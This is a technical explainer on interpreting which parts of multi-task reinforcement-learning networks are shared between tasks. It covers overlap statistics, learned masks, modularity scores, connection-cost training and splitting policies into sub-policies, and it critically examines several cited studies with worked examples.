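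P(no overlap) = 56/64 × 55/63 × 54/62 × … × 49/57 ≈ 0.32

The probability of at least one shared unit by chance is therefore about 68%. It is 26% for two or more, 5% for three or more, and 0.6% for four or more. Four shared units would be hard to explain by chance, but a single one is not meaningful.

But a diagram with six sub-tasks has 15 pairs to compare. If we treat the pairs as independent, there is a 57% chance that at least one pair shares three or more units, and readers will notice that pair.

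In real networks, the sets of highlighted units also overlap more than this calculation suggests, because some units are always active and others never are. If half of the 64 units are dormant, both sets fall among the remaining 32. The expected overlap doubles to 2 units, and the chance of at least one shared unit rises to 93%. A better baseline would be the overlap between sub-tasks that should have little in common. If the two microwave sub-tasks share no more units than "open microwave" and "put apple on sinkbasin", their overlap is not evidence that any units are specific to microwaves.

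The size of the highlighted sets matters too. A common measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), which is the Jaccard similarity from the previous section under another name. If each task uses a random share p of the network, the expected IoU is about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p).

*Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) reports that the IoU between the parameters used by two tasks of a self-driving model "surged" from 8.35% when each task used 10% of the parameters to 39.25% when each used 50%. Random selections of the same sizes would give 5.3% and 33.3%, so most of the increase comes from each task using more parameters. The overlap fell from about 1.6 times the value expected by chance to 1.2 times.

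IoU can also be misleadingly low when one task's parts all lie inside the other's. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) studied a network that used 3.8 times as many weights to multiply numbers as to add them. Even if every weight used for adding were also used for multiplying, the IoU would be only 1/3.8, or about 0.26. They therefore also report the intersection divided by the smaller set, which would be 1 in this case.

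### Learning a mask for each task

All of this assumes that we already know which parts a task uses, and activity alone can't show that. Csordás and colleagues instead search for the weights a task needs by learning a mask, a list of ones and zeros marking which weights to keep and which to set to zero.

Liu, Laux and colleagues (2026), in *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation*, applied a version of this method to reinforcement learning. Their agent is a DQN that handles several tasks with one network. Its outputs, the estimated returns for each action, are known as Q-values. The procedure has five steps:

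1. Freeze the weights of the trained network.
2. Give each weight w_i an adjustable number l_i, and calculate p_i = 1 / (1 + e^(−l_i)), which lies between 0 and 1. If p_i is above 0.5, the mask keeps the weight. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero.
3. Pick one task, sample states for it, and compare the Q-values of the full network with those of the masked network.
4. Adjust the numbers l_i to reduce the loss, L = average of (Q − Q_masked)² + λ Σ p_i.
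5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other task, then compare the masks.

The first term of the loss is lower when the masked network's Q-values are closer to the original's. The second is a sparsity penalty, which is lower when the mask removes more of the network. The constant λ sets the balance between them.

Step 4 has a technical obstacle. Gradient descent needs small changes in l_i to have small effects, but a mask value jumps straight from 0 to 1. The usual trick, called a straight-through estimator, is to compute the Q-values with the hard mask and then compute the gradient as if the mask value were p_i. Let g_i be the slope of the error with respect to the masked weight. The gradient for l_i is then

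p_i (1 − p_i) (w_i g_i + λ).

The factor p_i (1 − p_i) is always positive, so l_i rises only if w_i g_i is below −λ. The mask therefore keeps a connection only if strengthening it would reduce the error at a rate greater than λ.

Learning a mask can give a network a new ability as well as find an existing one. Ben-Iwhiwhu (2022), in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks*, kept a network's weights fixed and taught agents new tasks by learning only masks. Combining old masks let an agent solve tasks whose rewards were too rare for it to learn them from scratch. So when a masked network performs a task well, some of that ability may come from the search for the mask rather than from the original network. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by training the mask to reproduce the original network's Q-values rather than to earn rewards. Learning masks for an untrained network in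 the same way would show how much risk remains, but they report no such comparison.

### What the underwater agent's masks had in common

Liu and colleagues studied two environments. In MiniGrid, a simple grid world, the agent collects objects of one colour. In HoloOcean, an underwater simulator, it steers a vehicle in search of one species. A group of inputs tells the network which task it has: the input for the requested colour or species is 1, and those for the others are 0. These are the results:

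| | MiniGrid | HoloOcean |
|---|---|---|
| Weights removed | 12.82% | 33.37% |
| Of the rest, in every task's mask | 96.84% | 98.23% |
| Of the rest, in only one task's mask | 1.58% | 1.45% |
| Share of these task-specific weights that start at the inputs naming the task | 81.25% | 85.46% |

*Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring* (Laux, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's training and gives layer sizes that imply 23,552 weights for the HoloOcean network. About 15,700 of these remain after masking, and only about 230 of the remaining weights are specific to one task.

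Chance can't explain this much agreement between the masks on which weights can be removed. If four independent masks each kept 40% of the weights, together they would cover 87% of the network, as the MiniGrid masks do, but only about 3% of the covered weights would be in all four. Liu and colleagues conclude that the network has learned a lot of common knowledge and uses only about 1.5% of its weights to tell the tasks apart. But the masks might agree for several less interesting reasons.

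How much of the network counts as shared depends partly on λ, the penalty for each weight a mask keeps. If λ were 0.001, a mask would keep any weight whose removal raised the average squared error by more than 0.001, even if that weight barely affected what the agent does. Raising λ to 0.01 would remove many more weights. If λ were close to zero, masks would keep every weight with even a slight effect, and almost the whole network would count as shared. Liu and colleagues argue that the shared weights are mostly not redundant, because the masks would otherwise have removed them. This holds only if λ was high enough, and they don't report its value or try others. The masks removed just 13% of the MiniGrid weights, which suggests that λ was low.

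Matching Q-values is also a stricter requirement than choosing the same actions. If the full network gives "forward" 5.0 and "left" 3.0, and the masked network gives them 4.5 and 3.4, the agent still goes forward. The loss still includes squared errors of 0.25 and 0.16, so training favors keeping weights that don't affect the agent's choice.

The tasks hardly differ. Finding crabs and finding shells require the same steering, sense of position and reaction to the edge of the search area. One would hope for extensive sharing between such similar tasks, but finding it is little evidence of whether an agent would share as much between opening a door and heating an egg.

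In HoloOcean, the agent may not have learned to treat the tasks differently. Liu and colleagues say that the full network tended towards a suboptimal policy that performed similarly on every task. The rewards that Laux and colleagues chose help explain this. The vehicle receives a large reward for finding every organism of the requested type and a large penalty for straying too far, but there is no extra penalty for passing an organism of the wrong type. Sweeping the whole area therefore works for every species. An agent that did this would need almost no task-specific weights, and its 98% sharing would be a result of never having learned to tell the tasks apart. In MiniGrid, by contrast, the agent receives a large penalty for bumping into an object of the wrong colour.

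*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents that also learned to predict what would happen next developed internal states clearly separated by task. Without this extra training, the internal states collapsed into a much narrower range. So two tasks can look alike inside a network either because they share a skill or because the network has failed to separate them.

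### Task-specific weights by construction

Most of the task-specific weights start at the inputs that identify the task. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the network relies on these inputs to distinguish tasks. It must, since nothing else specifies what the agent should look for, but the way these inputs work also affects how many task-specific weights are counted there.

During the blue task, the input for "red" is 0, so its outgoing weights contribute 0 × w = 0. The blue task's mask can remove them without causing any error, and the sparsity penalty favours doing so. During the red task, the same input is 1 and its weights may matter. Weights from the "red" input can therefore be useful only in the red mask. Any network that used these inputs would show the same result, wherever it stored information about colours.

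This also complicates the finding that most masked networks in MiniGrid did best on the task they were made for and worse on others, which Liu and colleagues describe as effective specialisation. The red mask has probably removed the weights from the "blue" input. On the blue task, the masked network then gets no useful instruction and would do badly even if its ability to find blue objects were intact. A fairer test would keep all the weights from the task inputs and mask only the others.

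The blue mask performed less consistently than the rest, which may have to do with training. Liu and colleagues list red, blue, purple and grey as the training colours, but Laux and colleagues trained on red, green, yellow and grey and held back blue and purple for testing. If the masks come from the network Laux and colleagues trained, its training did not include the blue and purple tasks.

### Learning the same thing twice

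Two tasks can use different weights even when they need the same ability. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a network that received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d, both modulo 100. The two sums had separate input and output units, but a single adding circuit in the middle could have computed both.

The network learned to add twice, once for a + b and once for c + d, using largely separate weights. With the mask for a + b, it got 100% of the a + b sums right but only 1% of the c + d sums, no better than guessing. The researchers then inverted the mask, keeping only the weights that it had removed. The inverted network got 94% of the c + d sums right and only 20% of the a + b sums.

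When Csordás and colleagues instead trained a network to add or multiply the same pair of numbers, with shared inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights, mainly in the first and last layers. They conclude that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves the network than on how similar the tasks are. They suggest that a network cannot easily send data from different sources to a common circuit, because the weights that carry the data also transform it.

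The underwater tasks all use the same sensors and actions, so given this finding we would expect them to share much of the network even without a common skill. The finding also means that two sub-tasks may need the same ability even when a diagram shows no shared region. For example, a household agent might have learned to open doors once for the microwave and again for the fridge.

Tasks can also share weights because the network has too few free ones. Csordás and colleagues trained another network on a series of digit-recognition tasks that differed only in how the pixels were scrambled, and froze the weights that each task used. Later tasks shared few weights with earlier ones until the free weights ran out, and then shared many. The MiniGrid agent has only 32 units in each hidden layer, so tasks might share less in a larger agent. For reasons like these, Csordás and colleagues mostly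 avoid drawing conclusions from the amount of sharing, and instead measure how removing the weights affects performance.

A node-link diagram can also mislead readers when two tasks use the same unit through entirely different weights. Csordás and colleagues compare such units to wires, which transmit information without doing the computation. The tasks would appear to overlap if the diagram highlighted units (circles), but not if it highlighted weights (lines).

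### Networks with built-in routes

Another approach is to design a network in which sharing is easier to see. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) divides a policy network into blocks of units, called modules, and adds a second network to route information between them. These modules are part of the design, unlike groups that researchers find afterwards from units' joint activity. The larger version has four layers of four modules each.

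At every step, the routing network takes in the task and the current state, and decides how much each module should receive from each module in the layer before:

input to module i = Σ_j p_ij × (output of module j),

where the probabilities p_ij add up to 1 for each receiving module. Because the routes are probabilities rather than on-off switches, training can adjust them gradually. The team drew them as red lines, darker for higher probabilities, and put blue boxes around the parts that pairs of tasks had in common.

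These pictures have a firmer basis than a diagram of activity because the network actually uses p_ij. Tasks with similar probabilities combine the same modules in similar proportions. The routes also seem to reflect the tasks. On a t-SNE map of all 48 probabilities, opening and closing a drawer were close together, as were opening and closing a window, although the network's task inputs don't indicate that these tasks are related. But the routing network also receives the current state, so the similarity might come from similar scenes rather than a shared skill.

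Chance overlap is a problem here too. The larger network has 12 modules that each receive input from four others. If the strongest line into each of these 12 were random, two tasks would share 3 of the strongest lines on average, and at least one 97% of the time. Ten tasks also give 45 pairs from which to choose an example.

A dark line can also exaggerate a module's role, since its contribution, like that of any connection, depends on the sender's output as well.

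The routing helps the agent learn. On 50 tasks with a simulated robot arm, the larger version succeeded 60.0% of the time, compared with 35.5% for an ordinary network with separate outputs for each task. An ordinary network with 4.2 times as many weights reached 50.3%, so size doesn't explain the difference. Routes that use a single module per layer would be the easiest to read, but forcing the agent to choose them cut its success rate to 22.9%. Yang and colleagues attribute this to unstable training.

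*SCALAR* (2026) also finds that partial sharing works best. Its agent learns skills for a game with goals such as killing eight orcs, using a three-layer network for each skill. The agent succeeded at the orc task about 60% of the time when the skills shared one or two layers, versus about 50% when they shared all or none. The designers chose which layers to share, so they didn't have to search for the common part, but it is still as hard to interpret as any other network.

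### The same units at different levels

The underwater study does not explain how an agent can do different things with nearly the same weights. One possibility is that the same units are active in every task but at different levels. Suppose the shared weights give a unit a sum of 0.4, to which the task inputs add 0.3 for "red" and 0.9 for "blue". Its activation would be 0.7 in one task and 1.3 in the other, but a diagram that marks units only as on or off would show no difference.

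Two studies of maze-solving agents suggest that this happens. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels in an agent's convolutional network that tracked the goal's location. By changing the activations in these channels, they could partly control where the agent went. An agent with several goals might therefore have a separate set of channels for each.

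Other researchers later trained an agent on Heist, a maze game with up to four things to collect: a blue, a green and a red key, which open locks in that order, and finally a gem. To compare the goals, they built a T-shaped maze and had the agent follow the same path four times, changing only the object at the end. In the later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all four objects. Their activity rose and fell in a similar pattern along the path for each object, with average correlations of 0.96 in the third layer and 0.93 in the fourth, but the level of activity differed between objects.

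The activation levels seem to mark where the agent still has to go. In one channel, the values were strongly negative in parts of the maze with objects left to collect. Each time the agent collected an object, the values around it moved towards zero, and the channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8 over an episode. Under a rule that calls a unit active when its output is above zero, this channel would count as off at both the start and end of the episode, even though it carries important information throughout.

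The researchers confirmed that the levels affect behaviour. They put each object in a different arm of a cross-shaped maze without locks. With its activations unchanged, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth layer made it go for the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key, but only 52% of the time. In another test, they set the activations for three of the four arms to zero, and the agent always went to the remaining arm, whatever objects the other three held. The levels may therefore reflect places more than particular keys.

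Some channels did specialise. In the first layer, five distinguished the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. The sharing begins in later layers, so readers could conclude that each goal has its own part of the network or that all goals share one, depending on which layer a diagram shows. The evidence comes from one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, and nobody knows how common this kind of coding is. A diagram could easily allow for it by using a colour scale that includes negative activations.

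All-or-nothing masks lose information in a similar way. *Soft Conflict-Resolution Decision Transformer for Offline Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examined a method that blocks parameters when training on different tasks would change them in opposite directions. It found that the method wrongly blocked about 1,550 parameters ranked in the top 30% for importance, and that restoring them raised the average success rate by 4.45%.

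### What the shared part is about

Even when two sub-tasks clearly share units, those units may represent different things in different agents. Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, trained two agents to reach a goal in a branching maze, one with DQN and the other with PPO. The agents had the same network apart from the outputs, and both solved the maze.

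The researchers then measured which places in the maze produced similar activations. The DQN agent's activations were similar at equivalent positions in the maze's structure, such as matching branches, even if the agent had to turn in different directions. The PPO agent's were similar at places where the best action was the same, even if those places had nothing else in common. This difference makes sense because DQN learns to estimate returns, while PPO learns mainly to choose actions. A third algorithm, which estimates returns like DQN but collects data like PPO, gave a similar result to DQN.

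A shared region may therefore mean different things depending on the learning algorithm. REVEAL-IT's household agent learned with PPO. If it behaves like the maze agent, two sub-tasks might share units because they call for the same command at some point, not because both require the agent to know where the microwave is. The underwater agent learned with a variant of DQN, so its shared weights might instead reflect similar expected returns.

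### When new tasks reuse old units

Sharing can also harm an agent. When a network learns one task after another, it often loses the earlier ability, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The forgetting is worst between tasks of intermediate similarity, rather than between the least similar tasks.

Lee, Sarao Mannelli and colleagues (2022), in *Maslow's Hammer for Catastrophic Forgetting*, offer an explanation based on units. They trained a small "student" network to imitate one fixed "teacher" network and then another, and varied how similar the teachers were. Each teacher had one hidden unit and the student had two, so it had room to learn both tasks perfectly. The first task occupied one of the student's units and left the other almost inactive. What happened next depended on the second task:

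- If the second teacher was nearly identical to the first, the student reused the occupied unit, which needed little change.
- If the teachers had nothing in common, the student brought the idle unit into use and left the other mostly alone.
- If they were moderately similar, the student did some of both. It altered the occupied unit to suit the new task, which damaged the old ability.

The name comes from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's remark that someone whose only tool is a hammer is tempted to treat everything as a nail.

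Lee and colleagues found the same tendency in a network that learned to classify pictures of clothing. There they measured a unit's importance to a task as the increase in error when they masked it, and multiplied and summed the importances for the two tasks:

overlap = Σ_i I_i(task 1) × I_i(task 2)

For example, if two units have importances of 0.30 and 0.01 for the first task and 0.28 and 0.02 for the second, the overlap is 0.084. If their importances for the second task are instead 0.01 and 0.30, the overlap is 0.006. This measure is better than counting the units active in both tasks, because a unit that is always active but makes no difference adds nothing to the overlap. The overlap was generally higher for more similar tasks, as the explanation predicts.

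These networks learned from correct answers rather than rewards, and most had very few units, so the result may not carry over to large agents. But REVEAL-IT's agent also practises its sub-tasks in sequence, and a box around shared units could mark a useful common ability or a place where one sub-task is overwriting another. Measuring the agent's success at the older sub-task before and after it practises the newer one would help distinguish the two. *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method meant to prevent such overwriting. The method scores units for each task and limits changes to the important ones, termed "RL skill neurons", while the agent learns something new.

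Skills within one network can depend on each other to widely varying degrees. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tried to remove ten skills, one at a time, from a robot's vision-language-action model by reversing the weight changes associated with each. After every edit, the robot attempted all ten tasks 20 times each. Five skills could be suppressed selectively, and three resisted removal. Suppressing either of the other two made the robot fail at the remaining tasks as well.

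## Grouping units into modules and sub-policies

A person who knows which units two tasks share still has hundreds of units to interpret. A diagram with only a few parts, each with a clear function, would be much easier to read. Researchers have tried grouping units that are active together, training networks so that groups form, and splitting one policy into many simpler ones. These methods define a part in very different ways, and a part isn't always a sub-skill.

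### Linking units that rise and fall together

In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) grouped the units of a DQN that drives a simulated taxi, which has to deliver passengers without running out of fuel. They used a model checker to choose which states to analyze. This program works through every relevant state the trained agent can reach and calculates the exact probability of an event. The taxi was certain to complete its first job, which involved 12 states, and to complete two jobs, which involved 206.

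They recorded every unit's activation in each state and calculated the correlation between every pair. A correlation of 1 means that two units rise and fall exactly in step. In the resulting co-activation graph, circles represent units, as in a node-link diagram, but lines represent correlations rather than network connections, so a strong line can join two units in the same layer even though the network doesn't connect them.

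Correlation solves one of the problems with brightness, because multiplying a unit's activations by 100 changes neither its correlations nor the graph. But a unit that gives the same output in every state, such as a silent ReLU unit, has no defined correlation with any other unit.

Suppose that units 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.6, units 3 and 4 also have 0.6, units 2 and 3 have 0.3, and all other pairs have zero. To rank units, Gross and Spieker use PageRank, originally a method for ranking web pages:

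PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d Σ_j A_ij PR(j) / k_j

Here N is the number of units, A_ij is the correlation between units i and j, k_j is the sum of unit j's correlations, and d is usually 0.85. A unit ranks highly if it correlates with other units that rank highly. In the example, units 2 and 3 score 0.30 and units 1 and 4 score 0.20.

The ranking doesn't measure influence on the agent's actions. Ten units that all carry the same signal would rank highly because they correlate, even if removing any single one wouldn't change those actions.

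### Modularity and the Louvain method

To judge how well a set of groups fits the graph, Gross and Spieker use modularity, Q. It compares the links inside the groups with the links we would expect there by chance:

Q = (1/2m) Σ_ij (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m) δ(c_i, c_j)

The total weight of all links is m, and δ(c_i, c_j) is 1 if units i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise. In the example, m is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.5. If units 1 and 2 form one group, their link counts once in each direction, which gives 1.2. Their sums k are 0.6 and 0.9, so the amount expected by chance is (0.6 + 0.9)² / 3 = 0.75. The excess is 0.45. Units 3 and 4 give the same result, so

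Q = (0.45 + 0.45) / 3 = 0.30.

The Louvain method searches for the grouping with the highest Q. Each unit starts in its own group, which gives the example a Q of −0.26. The method then moves one unit at a time into whichever neighbouring group raises Q the most. Joining units 1 and 2 raises Q to 0.02, and joining 3 and 4 raises it to 0.30. Next, the method treats each group as a single unit and checks whether merging groups would raise Q. Merging these two would lower Q to 0, so the method stops.

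Because the method looks for the highest Q, it can find groups where no natural ones exist. For example, twelve units might respond to successive stretches of a circular route, with each unit correlating equally with its two neighbors and with no others. The circle has no natural dividing points, yet cutting it into three groups of four gives a Q of 0.42.

### The taxi and the cleaning robot

That is higher than any value in the experiments. Gross and Spieker compared the taxi's two jobs, then divided the 206 states into critical and non-critical ones. A state is critical if the network's highest and lowest Q-values for the possible actions differ by at least 100. (These Q-values are unrelated to modularity.) Gross and Spieker also studied a cleaning robot whose network has four hidden layers of 512 units.

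| States compared | Modularity Q | Overlap of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi: one job (12 states), two jobs (206) | 0.29, 0.25 | 97% |
| Taxi: critical (22), non-critical (184) | 0.25, 0.23 | 93% |
| Robot: running out of energy, entering the wrong room | 0.37, 0.35 | 95% |

Gross and Spieker conclude from the overlaps that the same regions of the network handle both situations in each pair. This may be right, but they don't report the group sizes or the overlap expected by chance. If one group contained 90% of the units and the other 10%, two unrelated groupings with those sizes would still match on about 82% of the units.

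For two jobs, the top-ranked inputs were the passenger's destination and the number of jobs completed. When the researchers removed their connections, the probability of completing two jobs fell from 1 to 0.25, as if the taxi were choosing among the four possible destinations at random. For one job, the top-ranked inputs were the fuel level, the destination's x-coordinate and the number of jobs completed, and removing their connections reduced the probability of success to zero.

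The high rankings of the last two inputs are odd, because neither input changes during the first job. The first passenger always has the same destination, and the number of completed jobs stays at zero until the drop-off. Their correlations must therefore come from states after the drop-off, if the 12 include any, or from the way the program handles undefined values. Removing a constant input can still ruin the policy, because the input's weights act like an extra bias. A comparison with removing a low-ranked input would also help, but there is none.

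Gross and Spieker note that their full method needs an agent without memory and an exact model of the environment, and that the model checker can't handle too many states. Without a model, one can collect states by running the agent, but some may be missing. They also don't identify what any of the groups does, which is a more basic limitation for anyone interested in sub-skills.

### Groups without separate jobs

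In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) tested whether groups usually have separate jobs, using a network whose groups they designed themselves. The network had two halves of 100 units, and each half received one handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the two digits, depending on whether both were odd or both even. Each half only has to pass on whether its digit is odd, so the halves could easily specialise.

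The researchers varied the share p of possible connections between the halves. Here Q measures connections rather than correlations, and it works out as

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p).

With two equal groups, the modularity score Q can't exceed 0.5. At Q = 0.35, when about 18% of the possible connections between the halves existed, the halves showed little or no specialisation. Two of the three measures of specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, with fewer than 1% of those connections left. So a network can look clearly divided in a diagram even when both halves have much the same function.

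Groups of units in ordinary networks can still be meaningful. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compared groups found by an algorithm with random groups in classification networks. The algorithm's groups were more likely to be highly important to the network's accuracy, and their units tended to respond to similar input features, but the groups didn't specialise in particular classes. Grouping by weights or by activity gave similar results.

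### Training a network to form modules

*Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (Golechha, 2024) found that trained networks were very hard to divide into separate groups, and changed the training in response. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) had already proposed a training method that also improves the diagram. The method gives every unit a position on the page and penalizes long connections. In one test, a network trained to calculate two formulas with different inputs split into two visibly separate halves, one for each formula.

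Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, applied the idea to reinforcement learning. They trained PPO agents to move around small grids, and added a connection cost to the actor's loss:

L_cc = λ Σ log((d_ij − d_s)|w_ij| + 1)

d_ij = √((x_j − x_i)² + (y_j − y_i)²)

Here x is a unit's position within its layer, from 0 to 1, and y is the layer's number. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty, and d_s = 0.95 is subtracted from every length.

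The published distance formula has y_i + y_j where the version above has y_j − y_i. The plus sign must be a misprint. With a minus sign, the distance between units in neighbouring layers runs from 1 to √2, the range given in the paper's appendix. A plus sign would make every connection between the last two layers at least 5 long, and moving a unit sideways would hardly change the penalty.

Subtracting d_s leaves a length of 0.05 for a straight connection and about 0.46 for the longest diagonal. With a weight of 0.5, their penalties are log(1.025) = 0.025 and log(1.23) = 0.21, so the diagonal's penalty is about eight times as large. The logarithm also makes the penalty smaller for a few strong connections than for many weak ones. At a length of 1, two connections of weight 1 have a total penalty of 2 × log 2 = 1.39, whereas a single connection of weight 2 has a penalty of log 3 = 1.10.

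At regular intervals, the program takes the ten units in each layer with the largest total weights and swaps each with another unit in its layer if this lowers the cost. A swap doesn't affect the agent's behaviour. Units that work closely together end up near each other, whereas in an ordinary node-link diagram the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Inputs and actions move too, so the input for the goal's horizontal position ends up close to the actions "left" and "right".

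Towards the end of training, the program deletes connections less than 1% as strong as the strongest in their layer, then trains the agent further without the penalty.

### Finding and scoring the modules

Soligo and colleagues also wanted to find the modules automatically rather than by eye. The standard Louvain method works badly here because its estimate of how many connections would occur by chance assumes that any two units can connect. In a layered network, only neighbouring layers connect, so the method tends to split modules that span many layers. Inputs that feed many units also cause problems. The modified version groups the other units first, assigns each input to the module it connects to most strongly, and then merges neighbouring modules as long as this improves the sum of two scores.

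One score is isolation, the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside it:

I = W_int / (W_int + W_ext)

If the absolute weights inside a module add up to 9 and those crossing its border add up to 1, its isolation is 0.9. The network's score is the average isolation of its modules.

The other score measures agreement between groups based on weights and groups based on correlated activity. It is called the adjusted Rand index (ARI), and it counts the pairs of units that belong together in both groupings:

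ARI = (n − E) / (½(s + f) − E)

Here s and f are the numbers of pairs that share a group under each grouping, n is the number that do so under both, and E is the value of n expected by chance, which is s × f divided by the number of all possible pairs. For example, let six units form the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6} by weight, and {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6} by activity. Then s = 6, f = 7, n = 4 and E = 42/15 = 2.8, so the ARI is 1.2/3.7 = 0.32. Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. (The formula in the paper omits the division by the number of pairs, and it would divide by zero for identical groupings, so this is the standard version.)

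The agreement, averaged over the three environments, rose from 0.24 with the weakest penalty (λ = 0.01) to 0.83 with the strongest (λ = 0.15). The high values are partly a result of the method, because the program chooses mergers partly to raise this score. The low value is a reason for caution about co-activation graphs, since units that are active together may not be strongly connected to each other in a network not trained to be modular.

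### Disabling a module

The modules handled movement along different axes. In one task, the agent avoids moving obstacles in a three-dimensional grid, and its network formed one module for moving left and right, one for up and down, and one for forward and back. In another, the agent has to reach the correct one of two keys in a two-dimensional grid, and its network formed two modules, one for each axis.

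To test this, Soligo and colleagues disabled one module at a time by setting all its weights and biases to −50, then ran 10,000 episodes. The table shows how often the agent moved along the module's axis and how often it succeeded, before and after this change.

| Network | Axis of disabled module | Share of moves along that axis | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles (λ = 0.06) | forward/back | 36.1% → 6.3% | 0.77 → 0.40 |
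| 3D obstacles (λ = 0.06) | left/right | 42.6% → 6.2% | 0.77 → 0.45 |
| 3D obstacles (λ = 0.06) | up/down | 21.3% → 6.0% | 0.77 → 0.53 |
| Keys (λ = 0.12) | up/down | 51.0% → 2.4% | 0.94 → 0.35 |
| Keys (λ = 0.12) | left/right | 49.0% → 3.0% | 0.94 → 0.39 |
| Keys, weaker penalty (λ = 0.02) | up/down | 50.1% → 4.8% | 0.99 → 0.40 |
| Keys, weaker penalty (λ = 0.02) | left/right | 49.9% → 28.0% | 0.99 → 0.16 |

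Soligo and colleagues report a reduction of 83% for forward and back movement and 95% for up and down movement in the clearer of the two key networks. With the weaker penalty, the modules were less independent. Disabling one cut movement along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other cut it by only 42% (44% by the figures in the table). The second module mattered more for success, even though disabling it changed movement less.

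These effects are large, but each module includes the output units for its own actions, so setting those units' biases and incoming weights to −50 would suppress the actions almost regardless of what the rest of the module did. Disabling only the module's hidden units would be more informative, as would disabling random groups of the same size for comparison. The shares also count moves rather than episodes, so an episode in which the agent gets stuck moving left and right until the 100-step limit has a large influence on them.

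In the clearer key network, reversing the sign of every weight and bias in the up/down module made the agent move up or down 98.6% of the time, and its success rate fell to 0.14. Before the change, up and down moves reached the right key 37 times for every failure. Afterwards, they reached it once for every 103 failures. This suggests that the module controls both whether the agent moves along the vertical axis and which way it goes.

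Soligo and colleagues also argue that the remaining modules keep their decision-making ability when one is disabled, because the share of moves that end in failure doesn't rise. But successes fell much more than failures. In the 3D network, disabling the forward/back module cut the successes of left and right moves from 2.6 per failure to about 0.5. The share of failures therefore doesn't establish that the left/right module still works as well as before. It may, since an agent that can't move forward spends much longer among moving obstacles.

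### What the agent gives up

The connection cost makes agents perform somewhat worse. At the strength where modules appeared, average returns fell by 11.4% in the flat obstacle task, 12.5% in the 3D version and 0.8% in the key task. The networks also had 89% to 96.5% fewer weights and biases, and training took about 17% longer.

The networks may be easier to interpret partly because they earn less return. As Soligo and colleagues increased the penalty in the obstacle tasks, the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles, and eventually used only the goal's position. A diagram of such a network is easy to read partly because the agent has stopped avoiding obstacles. The diagram is accurate for that agent but a poor guide to how a better-performing agent works.

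Even a very sparse diagram can be misread. In some key networks, one action lost all its connections, so the agent appears never to use that action. But the action's output unit still has a score, and the agent can choose the action whenever all the other scores are lower.

The most useful finding came from Pong, where the method produced one small module instead of several. An agent with 37 weights and biases, instead of the usual 435, still won with a perfect average score of 21. Its diagram showed strong connections from the input for the opponent's position. The opponent follows the ball, so its position is a good clue to where the ball is, but an agent that relies on it could fail against a different opponent. When Soligo and colleagues retrained agents without this input, the agents performed only slightly worse. Earlier work had already found the same flaw in other Pong agents, so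 the researchers may have known what to look for. Even so, a person can see the problem in the diagram and use it to find a fix.

In *Recurrent Modular Structure in Spiking Neural Network Reinforcement Learning*, Ramavarapu, Udupi and Gautam (2026) instead decide on the modules in advance. Their network has a group of units for each action, and the agent takes the action whose group is most active. This design reached a higher final return than an ordinary layered actor in two control tasks and matched it in a third. Nobody has to search for the modules or guess their labels, but a label such as "push left" names an action rather than an ability.

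### Splitting a policy by its on-off patterns

Once we know which ReLU units are on (passing their sums through) and which are off, the network reduces to a single linear formula, because the remaining arithmetic is only multiplication and addition. *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition* (Alikhasi and Lelis, 2024) uses this to split a trained policy into many simpler ones.

One of their examples has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and a choice between two actions. The sigmoid function turns the output, which has a bias of 1, into the probability of one action. If both hidden units are off, the output is 1, so the agent chooses that action 73% of the time whatever it observes. If only the first unit is on, it contributes −(2x₁ + x₂ + 1), and the output becomes −2x₁ − x₂.

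These possibilities form a tree. The top represents the original policy. The two branches below it represent the policy with the first unit fixed off or fixed on, and the four below those have both units fixed. This makes seven sub-policies, and a layer of d hidden units yields

2^(d+1) − 1.

Fixing the units in a different order produces additional sub-policies. Each unit can be fixed off, fixed on or left free, so d units give 3^d sub-policies in total, or nine for two units.

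Some sub-policies behave in ways the agent never has. A unit that is fixed on passes its sum through even when the sum is negative, which it never does in the original network.

Alikhasi and Lelis used policy networks with only six hidden units so that they could try all 729 sub-policies of each one. A network with 64 hidden units would have about 3 × 10³⁰.

### Choosing the useful sub-policies

Alikhasi and Lelis turn a sub-policy into a reusable skill, called an option in reinforcement learning, by running it for a fixed number of steps. The agent can choose an option like any ordinary action, and gets control back when the option ends. With allowed lengths of 1 to 20 steps, 729 sub-policies give 14,580 candidate options, most of them useless.

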